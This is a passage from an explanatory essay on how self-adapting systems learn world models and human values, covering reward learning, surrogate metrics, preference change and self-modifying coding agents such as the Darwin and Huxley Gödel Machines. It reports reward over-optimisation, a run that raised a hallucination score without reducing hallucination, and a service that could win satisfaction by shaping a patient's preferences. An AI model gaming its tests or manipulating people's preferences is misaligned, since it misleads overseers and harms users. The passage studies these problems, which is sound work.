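Longer goals require a more accurate model, even from an agent that often fails. But in the last row, the error may be twice the true probability, so an agent can meet this standard without any information about an event that happens one time in a hundred. In medicine, that event might be a dangerous reaction.

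To recover a probability, the observer gives the agent an either-or goal. The agent must return to the same state and take the same action there, say, 100 times. It can aim for a particular result to occur either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its behaviour shows which it is aiming for. As the observer raises *r* from 0 to 100, a perfect agent switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" near the number of times it should expect the result to occur. If it switches at about 70, the probability is about 0.7.

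The theorem does not apply to agents that optimise only the next step. To get tonight's dose taken, the service needs to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely it is to succeed. Repetition is the right choice whether it succeeds 66 times in 100 against 65 without it, or 90 against 10. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such immediate goals puts no useful limits on the probabilities. An adaptation loop that always picks the structure with the best expected next reading could therefore work perfectly without a world model.

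*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others, whereas the theorem requires near-optimal performance across a wide range of goals. A single weak spot can ruin the guarantee even if it hardly ever matters. Richens and colleagues had tested such a case in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which made the guarantee worthless, but the average error of the recovered models still shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests that the result depends less on consistent performance across goals than its proof does, at least in an environment that small.

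Other researchers are extending these results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the original theorem's requirement that the agent fully observe its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents theorems about what robust decisions under uncertainty require.

The 2025 result does not replace the one about causal models, because an agent could have accurate probabilities for what follows each of its actions without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. For instance, it could accurately predict how likely a patient is to be both taking a painkiller and drowsy tomorrow, but still be wrong about what would happen if a doctor stopped the painkiller. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

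### A change of structure as the decision

To apply these theorems to a self-adapting system, an engineer could treat each change of structure as a decision. In the reminder service, the decision would be which of the three optional parts to switch on. The 2024 theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that decisions affect utility directly, and the parts affect value by changing other things, such as doses taken and the patient's mood. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they don't prove that it does.

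The engineer could restore the assumption by putting everything that follows the decision into the utility function. *U*(*s*, *c*) would then be the average value of running structure *s* for a patient in condition *c*. But the theorem takes the utility function as given, so it would assume the whole chain from structure to value. The recovered model would cover only *c*, which includes things like hearing and illness. The service's performance would prove that it had learned about patients' circumstances, but whoever wrote *U* would have supplied the relation between its structure and its value to them.

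The 2025 theorem fits better, because it concerns the effects of actions. If a service could reconfigure itself to achieve a wide range of long goals that included states such as "dose taken", it would have to contain good information about how each structure affects whether patients take their doses. But the theorem assumes that the agent can observe every state, and the reminder service can't detect whether the patient swallows a pill. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, but they do as patients age, and that every state is reachable from every other, which isn't true once a patient dies.

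Both theorems need the agent's goal as an input. In the painkiller example, suppose a quiet message to an alert patient is worth 2 rather than 1, perhaps because the patient hates noise. With the same 0.8 chance of drowsiness, the service would switch messages at *q* = 0.833. An observer who still assumed a value of 1 would calculate the chance of drowsiness as 0.6. To work out either what the service has learned about drowsiness or how much weight it gives to noise, the observer must already know the other. A system that tries to infer people's values from their behaviour faces a related difficulty.

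The theorems also treat the agent as a fixed policy outside the environment it models. This can work for a system with Weyns's two-part design if the managing system changes only the managed system, which then counts as part of the environment. If the managing system can also rewrite itself, a decision may change the policy that the observer is using to recover a model, and good performance under the old policy doesn't guarantee anything about the new one.

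A system inside the world also can't contain a complete model of it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) points out that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds that of any agent in it. The paper studies agents that use incomplete models and allow for the possibility that an adversary controls whatever the models leave unspecified. A self-adapting system has a further difficulty, because a complete model of its world would have to include the system itself, and therefore the model.

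### Prediction and understanding

Richens and Everitt say their result shows that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean a learned causal model. This agrees with psychological research, including work by Alison Gopnik and colleagues, on the importance of causal models in human thought. But philosophers often hold that understanding requires more than having the right information.

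Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately modest standard for understanding that a machine could meet. A system understands some property of a target if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable predictions. The model must also compress the data into something shorter than a list of every case, so a system that has only memorised its examples has no understanding. Other systems have understanding to different degrees.

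The recovered models don't necessarily meet even this standard. The theorems apply to an agent of any design, including, in principle, an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal. An observer could extract an accurate world model from this table, although the table compresses nothing. In practice the table would be far too large to store, which is a good reason to expect a capable agent to have something more compact. Wentworth's theorem makes that reason precise by penalizing memory use. But the need for compactness comes from limited storage, and good performance alone doesn't require it.

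Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet the modest standard, but that their understanding is "fractured". It tends to consist of separate pieces that work locally, with few general principles uniting them, and its internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the target. He doesn't claim that his standard is enough for the stronger kind of scientific understanding that explains how causes produce their effects. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) finds a similar fragmentation in agents built on language models. Parts of their world models are scattered among prompts, weights, databases, tools and control code, which makes them hard to inspect or update. This is a serious problem for a system that has to revise its model whenever it changes itself.

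A system may also contain information that it can't use for every purpose. When Claude broke its lines at the right length, the count that guided the breaks was separate from the one it reported. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model for planning, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Interventions like the concept swaps in Claude can show that a system uses a model. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then altered its internal representation of the board. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the position was unlike any in its training.

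Even a fully usable world model of this kind would not explain what each part of the system contributes. In the 2025 theorem, each action is a single unit. If the reminder service's actions were its eight structures, the recovered model would contain separate probabilities for each structure but would not explain why speech and repetition overlap. Comparing the structures would show how large the overlap is, but explaining it would require more information about how the parts work and how patients respond to them.

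The recovery algorithm's only input is the agent's policy, so a system with a copy of its own policy could run the algorithm and save the result in a form it could consult. If the theorem's conditions held, the system would have a table of how each change of structure affects the states it can observe, but the table would not show which of those states people prefer.

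## What can a system learn about human value from behaviour and feedback?

A world model can predict whether a patient will take a pill or unplug the device, but it doesn't represent which she would prefer. A system can learn that only from people, by watching what they do or asking them. Internet companies already watch people on an enormous scale, in a way that links changes in a system's structure directly to their effects on users.

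### Online experiments

In an *online controlled experiment*, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a website or app and compares how the groups behave. Random assignment avoids the confounding that affects a system's ordinary logs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts, most from online platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year.

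*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft experiment that compared six designs for a "Find a home" box on a property website. The best design raised revenue per user by almost 10%, and finding it did not require a model of why people clicked. A table of results for structures already tried is the least demanding grade of knowledge, but it connects structure to something that users did. Such results can also correct expert opinion. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, and the "helps" links of a goal model rely on the same kind of judgement.

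A reminder service with thousands of patients could test its three optional parts in the same way, but each result would be an average across patients. Suppose repetition led half the patients to take 10 more doses per 100, and the other half to take 8 fewer because they switched the device off. The average would be a gain of 1 dose per 100, so the service would turn repetition on for everyone.

Somebody also has to choose which outcome to compare, and a bad choice can be seriously misleading. During an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave one group of users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People whose first search had failed searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more useful than the results. Bing's executives had made query share and revenue per search two of their main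 goals, so the bug looked like a big improvement by their measures.

Kohavi and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the number of queries into factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of searching that ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose someone has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. If worse results raise this to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If the person then loses patience and has only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more often. In another Bing test, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately made the results worse, and users did gradually return less.

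An improvement can also cause a jump in revenue. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same title as the paper, Kohavi describes a new title layout that raised Bing's revenue by 12% without significantly hurting the main measures of users' experience. A system that recorded only revenue could not have told this improvement from the bug, because revenue rose in both cases.

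### Surrogate measures

Most experiments last between three days and three months, but companies care about results over a quarter or a year. They fill the gap with a *surrogate*, a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome. A *surrogate index* uses past data to combine several short-term measures into one prediction. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions that it needs:

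- *Surrogacy*: among users with the same index, the long-term outcome does not depend on which version they had.
- *Comparability*: short-term and long-term results have the same relation in the new experiment as in the past data.

The reminder service violates the surrogacy assumption. Without repetition, patients gave 70 acknowledgements and took 65 doses, or 0.93 doses per acknowledgement. With repetition, they gave 90 acknowledgements, which would mean 84 doses at the same ratio, but they took only 66 because repetition had given them a new reason to press the button.

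A change can even improve a surrogate and make the outcome worse, although improving the surrogate is good for the outcome. This is called the *surrogate paradox*. For example, repetition might get a patient to respond more often, and responding might help her remember her pills, but the noise might also drive her to unplug the device. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that an unmeasured factor affecting both the surrogate and the outcome can also produce the paradox. Medical researchers worry about this because regulators may approve a treatment based on a surrogate. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) gives the drug aducanumab as a case where a surrogate suggested a benefit that the primary outcome did not show.

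Sigerson and colleagues list several reversals on large platforms:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | time spent fell | time spent was above the control group's after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group | impressions rose by about 0.4% after a month | overall activity was lower after two years |
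| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | watch time was above the comparison group's after three months |

The workshop's participants thought that such reversals were rare, and that the short-term version of a measure usually predicts its long-term version well. At Netflix, launch decisions after two weeks would have matched decisions after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But *PROXIMA* (2026) reports a precision of 79% for launch decisions in a Netflix evaluation of 200 tests, which means that the later data did not support about a fifth of the launches chosen from the early data. The public evidence is also limited and selective, because companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large.

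These reassuring figures come from changes that people designed for many different reasons, so they may not apply to a system that searches for whatever raises the surrogate. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. This raises activity on day 7 but breaks the link that made that activity worth measuring.

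The long-term outcome in this work also differs from value to people, because it is a business measure, such as the number of people who use a service each day. A perfect surrogate would predict how many people come back, but they may come back out of habit or because they have no alternative.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Another approach tries to learn what people want from what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward that this behaviour would maximise. Since people make mistakes, many versions assume only that they choose better actions more often:

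*P*(*a* | *z*) = exp(β*Q*(*z*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*z*, *a*′))

Here *Q*(*z*, *a*) is the total reward that a person can expect after taking action *a* in situation *z*, and β sets how reliably she picks the better action. If *Q* is higher by 1 for one of two actions, she picks that action 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. The learner then searches for the reward that makes the person's recorded actions most probable.

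Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot looks on never shows it where the spare coffee is. They therefore describe learning as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows θ, the numbers that fix the reward, while the robot has only a probability for each possible θ. Both receive the same reward, and the best pair of strategies maximises

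𝔼[Σ γᵗ *R*(*z*ₜ, human's action, robot's action; θ)]

where γ again sets how much the future counts.

In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot can infer that she values paperclips and staples about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

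*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found similar behaviour in a simulated kitchen, where the human sometimes waited because picking up an ingredient might mislead the robot about the recipe. According to the paper, such methods are still far from handling the real world.

Developers of language models mostly rely on a simpler source of information, which is people's comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which they preferred. A *reward model* then learned a score *r* for each clip, on the assumption that

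*P*(person prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Much as with chess ratings, the difference between two scores predicts how often one option beats the other. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers fit the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −Σ log *P*(chosen preferred to rejected). They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a limit on how far its behaviour may move from where it started.

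The reminder service could use the same method by trying two structures in different weeks and asking the patient which week suited her better. With enough answers, the service could give each structure a score based on her judgement instead of a button press. But the learned score is still a stand-in, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers tacitly assume the behaviour that scores best on it is also best under the true reward.

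### What unlimited data would leave open

A quantity is *identifiable* from a kind of data if enough of that data would fix it uniquely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far different data identify a person's reward. They assumed unlimited data from a person who behaves exactly as the learning method expects. None of the data fix the reward for events that can't happen. Beyond that, the results include:

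| Data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour | any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour with errors that follow the formula for *P*(*a* \| *z*) | how the reward is spread over time and over the possible results of an action |
| Error-free comparisons of short episodes | the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of the rewards |
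| Comparisons of short episodes with Bradley–Terry errors | nothing |

Comparisons reveal more about the strength of a person's preferences when she sometimes makes mistakes. A patient who never made a mistake would always choose a taken dose over a missed one and a quiet morning over a noisy one, so her answers would not show whether the dose or the quiet mattered more to her. If she instead chose the dose 95% of the time and the quiet morning 73% of the time, the model would imply that her preference for the dose was about three times as strong. This inference works only if her mistakes follow the formula the model assumes.

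The remaining ambiguity is often harmless if the system only has to find the best behaviour in the environment where it learned. It becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose that a service learns by watching which actions a nurse chooses. When the nurse speaks to a certain patient, the patient takes the dose 65% of the time, and the nurse's choices imply that speaking is worth 0.30 on average. Two different rewards fit this equally well:

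- A taken dose is worth 1 and a missed dose −1, since 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.
- A taken dose is worth 0 and a missed dose 0.857, since 0.35 × 0.857 = 0.30.

Now suppose a clearer voice raises the share of doses taken to 90%. Speaking is then worth 0.80 under the reward that favours taken doses, but only 0.09 under the reward that favours missed ones. A system that had settled on the second reward would therefore avoid the improvement. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data fix only such averages, the learned reward could assign any average value to an action once its outcome probabilities change.

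This result matters for a system that changes its own structure, because a new structure can change what the system's actions lead to. In this example, the system can avoid the problem by asking the patient or the nurse to compare a morning with the dose and a morning without it. The theorem covers data that reveal only the average worth of actions, and comparisons of actual events reveal more.

### Two reasons for dismissing a reminder

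Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner has the right account of how people make mistakes. If it doesn't, the same behaviour can support opposite changes to its structure.

Consider a patient who dismisses the 8 a.m. reminder on 80% of mornings. She may dislike it, perhaps because she manages her medicine perfectly well without it. Or she may want the medicine but be getting her children ready for school, and dismiss the message without reading it. The service can't detect whether she takes the pill. With invented values, its options are:

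| | She dislikes the reminder | She is distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the reminder | 1 | −3 |
| Repeat it at 8:40 | −1 | 3 |

If both explanations predict dismissals on 80% of mornings, another dismissal is no evidence for either. A service that began by giving each a probability of 50% would still do so after a thousand mornings. A service that assumed people usually choose what they want would grow more confident with each dismissal that she dislikes the reminder. If she was actually distracted, it would drop a reminder she needed.

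Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward *R*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

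So even a record of what the patient would do in every situation is compatible with her wanting anything. Observing her in more environments reduces more ordinary kinds of ambiguity, but does not necessarily reduce this kind. The learner cannot avoid the risk by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward compatible with the record.

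A natural reply is that the learner should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always picks the worst action.

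A sensible account, in which the patient wants to be healthy and is sometimes distracted, is more complicated than any of these. Reversing both her wants and her planner gives an opposite account of similar complexity. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to measure it.

Values may still be learnable despite this result, but a system needs *normative assumptions* to learn them. These are assumptions about people's wants or mistakes that it can't derive from observing them. People clearly have some, since they judge one another to be distracted, forgetful or impulsive all the time, and often agree. But a designer who writes such assumptions into the system again supplies part of the relation between structure and value.

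### Over-optimising a learned score

Even a good learned score has errors, and a system that searches hard for high scores tends to find them. Suppose one possible message in 1,000 has a flaw that wrongly gives it a very high score. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 5 messages will come across a flawed one about 0.5% of the time, but one that picks from 1,000 will do so about 63% of the time. This is called *over-optimisation*, and it can happen even if the system cannot tamper with its evaluator.

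Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could compare the learned score with the score it was supposed to predict. They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, or how far the system's behaviour had moved from its starting point. The gold score first rose with the square root of this divergence, then levelled off or fell while the learned score kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines in systems that learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

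Newer work asks how much more feedback would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the real improvement that a system can get from *M* comparisons when its divergence may not exceed *K*:

improvement ≈ constant × √min(log *M*, *K*)

More optimisation helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*, after which the feedback limits further improvement. For a system that picks the best of *N* answers, the usual formula for *K* is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which gives about 8 when *N* is 8,192.

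To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a much larger gold model. They had each small model pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it achieved. For the smallest model, a curve based on √log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these results, and a straight line for only 57.1%. A curve based on log *M* accounted for 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

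Improvement grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, *M*. If it were strictly proportional to √log *M*, 300,000 comparisons would give only about 40% more improvement than 600. The formula also suggests that the number of options a system searches should grow no faster than the number of comparisons that bear on them. A reminder service with twenty on/off switches has over a million possible structures, and no patient will answer that many questions. By this rough rule, the service should choose from a short list and stay close to structures that people have judged.

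That advice goes beyond the experiments, in which a program judged written answers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Other methods reduce the damage, for example by combining several reward models or marking down uncertain scores, but they still require accurate information about what people want.

### Unstable preferences

All these methods treat people's answers and choices as signs of preferences that already exist. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that the judgements developers collect often don't reflect such preferences. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because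 they had no opinion but wanted to be helpful. In other cases people form a preference on the spot, and the wording or order of the questions can change it.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two collections of human ratings. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The conclusions therefore depend heavily on whose answers count, but this doesn't prove that the remaining answers were right. Consistent raters may also understand the same word differently, as when one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting.

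Asking people what they prefer can also change what they prefer. In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly swap a person's answer for a different one, and many people don't notice and then defend the answer they didn't give. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes earlier studies in which such swaps affected people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions. A system can't average out these errors as it could random ones, because they all shift answers in the direction of the manipulation.

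### Preferences that the system changes

A system that people use every day may change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. The person's reward depends on a parameter θ that can change over time, partly because of the system's actions. The same event can then have different values under her old preferences, *R*(θ), and her new ones, *R*(θ′).

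Suppose a patient wants to manage her medicine herself. At first she values a year of managing alone at 6 and a year of constant prompting from a service at 3. After a year of prompting, she depends on it and values managing alone at 2 and prompting at 8. If the service had not prompted her, her preferences would have stayed the same.

| Whose judgement counts | Managing alone | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
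| The patient at the start | 6 | 3 |
| The patient after a year of prompting | 2 | 8 |
| The patient as she is after whichever year she has had | 6 | 8 |

A service that maximised her satisfaction at the end of the year would choose prompting, and its records would show a very satisfied patient, even though prompting would have made her worse off by the standards she had at the start. More data can't settle which judgement should count, because each row of the table is an accurate report of what she would say.

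Always using the original preferences isn't a good answer either, because people are glad of some changes, such as learning to enjoy exercise. Carroll and colleagues compared eight plausible definitions of serving a person whose preferences can change. They found that each one either could fail to prevent undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence of this kind is unavoidable, so designers should try to govern it. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to lasting values. A patient who dismisses a reminder may want quiet at that moment and still be committed to staying well. They would judge a system partly by whether the person's values stay coherent and whether, on reflection, she endorses how they have changed. In a July 2026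 version of the paper, they add that expressed preferences alone aren't enough to distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

An online experiment can detect part of this influence. If a company gave prompts to a randomly chosen group of patients for a year and then asked all the patients how much they valued independence, a difference between the groups would show that prompting had changed their preferences, but not whether the change was for the better.

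### Asking, testing and staying uncertain

The service could ask the patient why she dismissed her reminder. Using the invented values, with both explanations at 50%, repeating the reminder has an expected value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1, and dropping it has an expected value of −1, so without asking, the service should repeat it. If it knew which explanation was true, it would always choose the right option, and the expected value would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. An honest answer is therefore worth 1, and the service should ask unless the question annoys her by more than that.

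A service could make this calculation only if it still treated both explanations as possible. If it were already certain that she disliked the reminder, it would calculate that asking had no value. The main practical attraction of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe is that the robot bases its actions on its current probabilities for θ, and so has a reason to keep learning.

The service can check her answers too. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions on different days, varying the wording and changing the order of the options. If she says on Monday that the reminder is a nuisance and on Thursday that she relies on it, the service should give both answers less weight.

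If asking is too intrusive, the service could instead test by moving the reminder to 8:40, when the children have left. Suppose she would still dismiss it 80% of the time if she disliked it, but only 20% of the time if she had only been distracted before. One dismissal at the new time would raise the probability that she dislikes it from 50% to 80%, and a second would raise it to 94%. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining different kinds of data and observing people in more than one environment. But the 20% is an assumption about how distraction works, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, some assumption of this sort has to come from outside the data.

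A system's uncertainty helps only if the possibilities it covers include the true one. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, θ never changes, the human knows its value, and the robot starts with a list of the possible values of θ. A real patient may be unsure what she wants, or the service's list may omit the true explanation. If she dismisses the reminder because the pills make her feel sick, but the list includes only dislike and distraction, two dismissals at 8:40 will lead the service to assign 94% probability to a wrong explanation. It will drop the reminder, and nobody will tell her doctor that the pills make her feel sick.

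## What do self-modifying AI agents learn when a test score stands in for value?

Developers of self-modifying AI agents have mostly avoided having to find out what people want by choosing tasks that a program can score. An *agent* here is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, by ordinary code called a *harness*. Because language models can write code, an agent can rewrite its own harness. Running the new version on a set of programming exercises then shows whether it solves more of them than the old one did.

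A self-modifying AI agent has an exact copy of its structure before and after every change, and it can easily measure how well it works. It uses the share of exercises it solves as a proxy for its value to people.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that grows a family tree of agents. Its name comes from a theoretical machine of Jürgen Schmidhuber's that would rewrite itself only after proving the rewrite beneficial. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test. Its first agent had only a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing whole files. From there the system repeated a cycle 80 times, without ever changing the language model's weights:

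1. It picks a parent from an archive of working agents. Agents with high scores and few working children are the likeliest choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes this feature into its code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a few programming tasks, and stronger children attempt more.
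5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench tasks ask for changes to existing software projects, while most Polyglot tasks ask for a short program in one of several languages. They also ran versions with part of the method missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
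| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds only on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These figures come from subsets of the tasks. On the whole of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The archive mattered most, because without it a bad change could spoil every later version built on that change. In the SWE-bench run, two agents in the line that led to the best agent scored lower than their parents before the scores recovered, so a system that accepted only improvements would have abandoned that line. The useful changes were sensible, such as viewing a file by line numbers, or making several attempts and having a language model choose the best.

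An engineer can read every change in the archive, along with the scores before and after it. The archive is a good record of which structures worked with one language model, but it doesn't show when they will work elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the harness evolved on SWE-bench raised the model's SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, while the harness evolved on Polyglot raised its Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. They present both results as evidence that the improvements carry over, but the second is barely a gain, and an engineer couldn't have predicted the difference from the archive.

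In a separate case study, Zhang and colleagues had the system try to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. One run improved the hallucination score without reducing hallucination. They warn that if a test misses some of what people want, self-modification could make the resulting faults worse with each generation.

### Scores and descendants

The Darwin machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that programs well will also be good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this on finished family trees of agents by comparing the score that had guided the search for each agent with the best score any of its descendants reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 for the Darwin machine and 0.444 for SICA, an earlier agent that edits its own full codebase (*Hierarchical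 Self-Improvement*, 2026).

A weak correlation is unsurprising, because a change can help with current tasks but make later changes harder. For example, a shortcut might help the agent solve a few more exercises but leave its code harder to modify. A better logging tool might not help it solve any more exercises right away, but still help it find faults later.

Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its *clade*, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Their estimate of an agent's potential is

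potential = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 15 each, while agent B passes 24 and its two children pass 30 and 36. A's own score is higher, at 50% to B's 40%. But A's clade has passed 60 of 180 tasks (33%) and B's has passed 90 (50%), so the Huxley machine is more likely to build on B.

This estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with the descendants' best scores when agents with more test results counted for more, after Wang and colleagues removed the results that would have made the comparison circular. When every agent counted equally, the correlation was 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444. On Polyglot, the advantage over SICA was large with either weighting.

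The Huxley machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin machine's and 30 (50.0%) for SICA's. These differences are too small to say much about which method is better. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the Huxley machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine 1,231. An agent that evolved in a longer run scored 40.1% on related tasks it had never seen, compared with 34.8% for its first ancestor.

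Wang and colleagues prove that a system given the true potential of every agent could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance counts and that the test environment resets between trials. These assumptions suit software development better than service to people. A reminder service that modified itself under them would give no weight to doses missed during development, and would ignore any effect that annoying a patient on Monday had on the patient's response on Tuesday.

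The clade measure improves predictions of which agents' descendants will do well. But it only counts how often those descendants succeed, so B would score the same 50% whether its children succeeded because of its logging tool or by luck.

### Diagnosis from several failures

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that earlier systems usually base each change to an agent on one failed task, although their archives contain many results that an agent could compare. Their system uses such comparisons to try to find out what is wrong with an agent before changing it. An agent can look for a recurring fault in its own logs from several tasks, or compare its log of one task with that of an agent from another branch of the tree that attempted the same task.

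Their mathematical model shows why this should help. It treats an agent as a list of capabilities, each either sound or faulty, and a task succeeds only if every capability it needs is sound. Suppose a failed task needs five capabilities and exactly one is faulty. A random guess at the faulty one is right one time in five. If a second task fails because of the same fault but needs only two of those five capabilities, the faulty one must be one of those two, so a random guess between them is right half the time.

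The reasoning depends on the two failures having a common cause. If they don't, the agent may repair shared capabilities that already work. Comparisons between branches can also mislead, because two agents from different branches may differ by many changes, and the feature noticed by the agent comparing them may not be the one that caused the difference in their results. Such comparisons can therefore be less controlled than the Mendel crosses to which Liu and colleagues liken them.

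With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the method raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the harness. The same harness scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of the harness-evolving systems here, this one comes closest to reasoning about cause and effect, but it diagnoses only why an agent failed an exercise.

In the Darwin machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test logs into instructions for the next change, and the agents can't edit it. *Hyperagents* (2026), another successor, puts this procedure in the same editable program as the agent, so the system can also change how it looks for improvements. Self-improvement then no longer requires that an agent that gets better at the task also gets better at modifying itself, which matters more outside programming.

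### Changes to weights and changes during use

SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), changes a language model's weights. When the model receives a new passage, it writes its own training material, called a "self-edit", and training on this updates the weights. The model learns to write better self-edits from a reward based on its performance after the update. This ties the reward directly to the effect of a change in structure, but it takes a lot of computation because every reward requires another round of training and testing.

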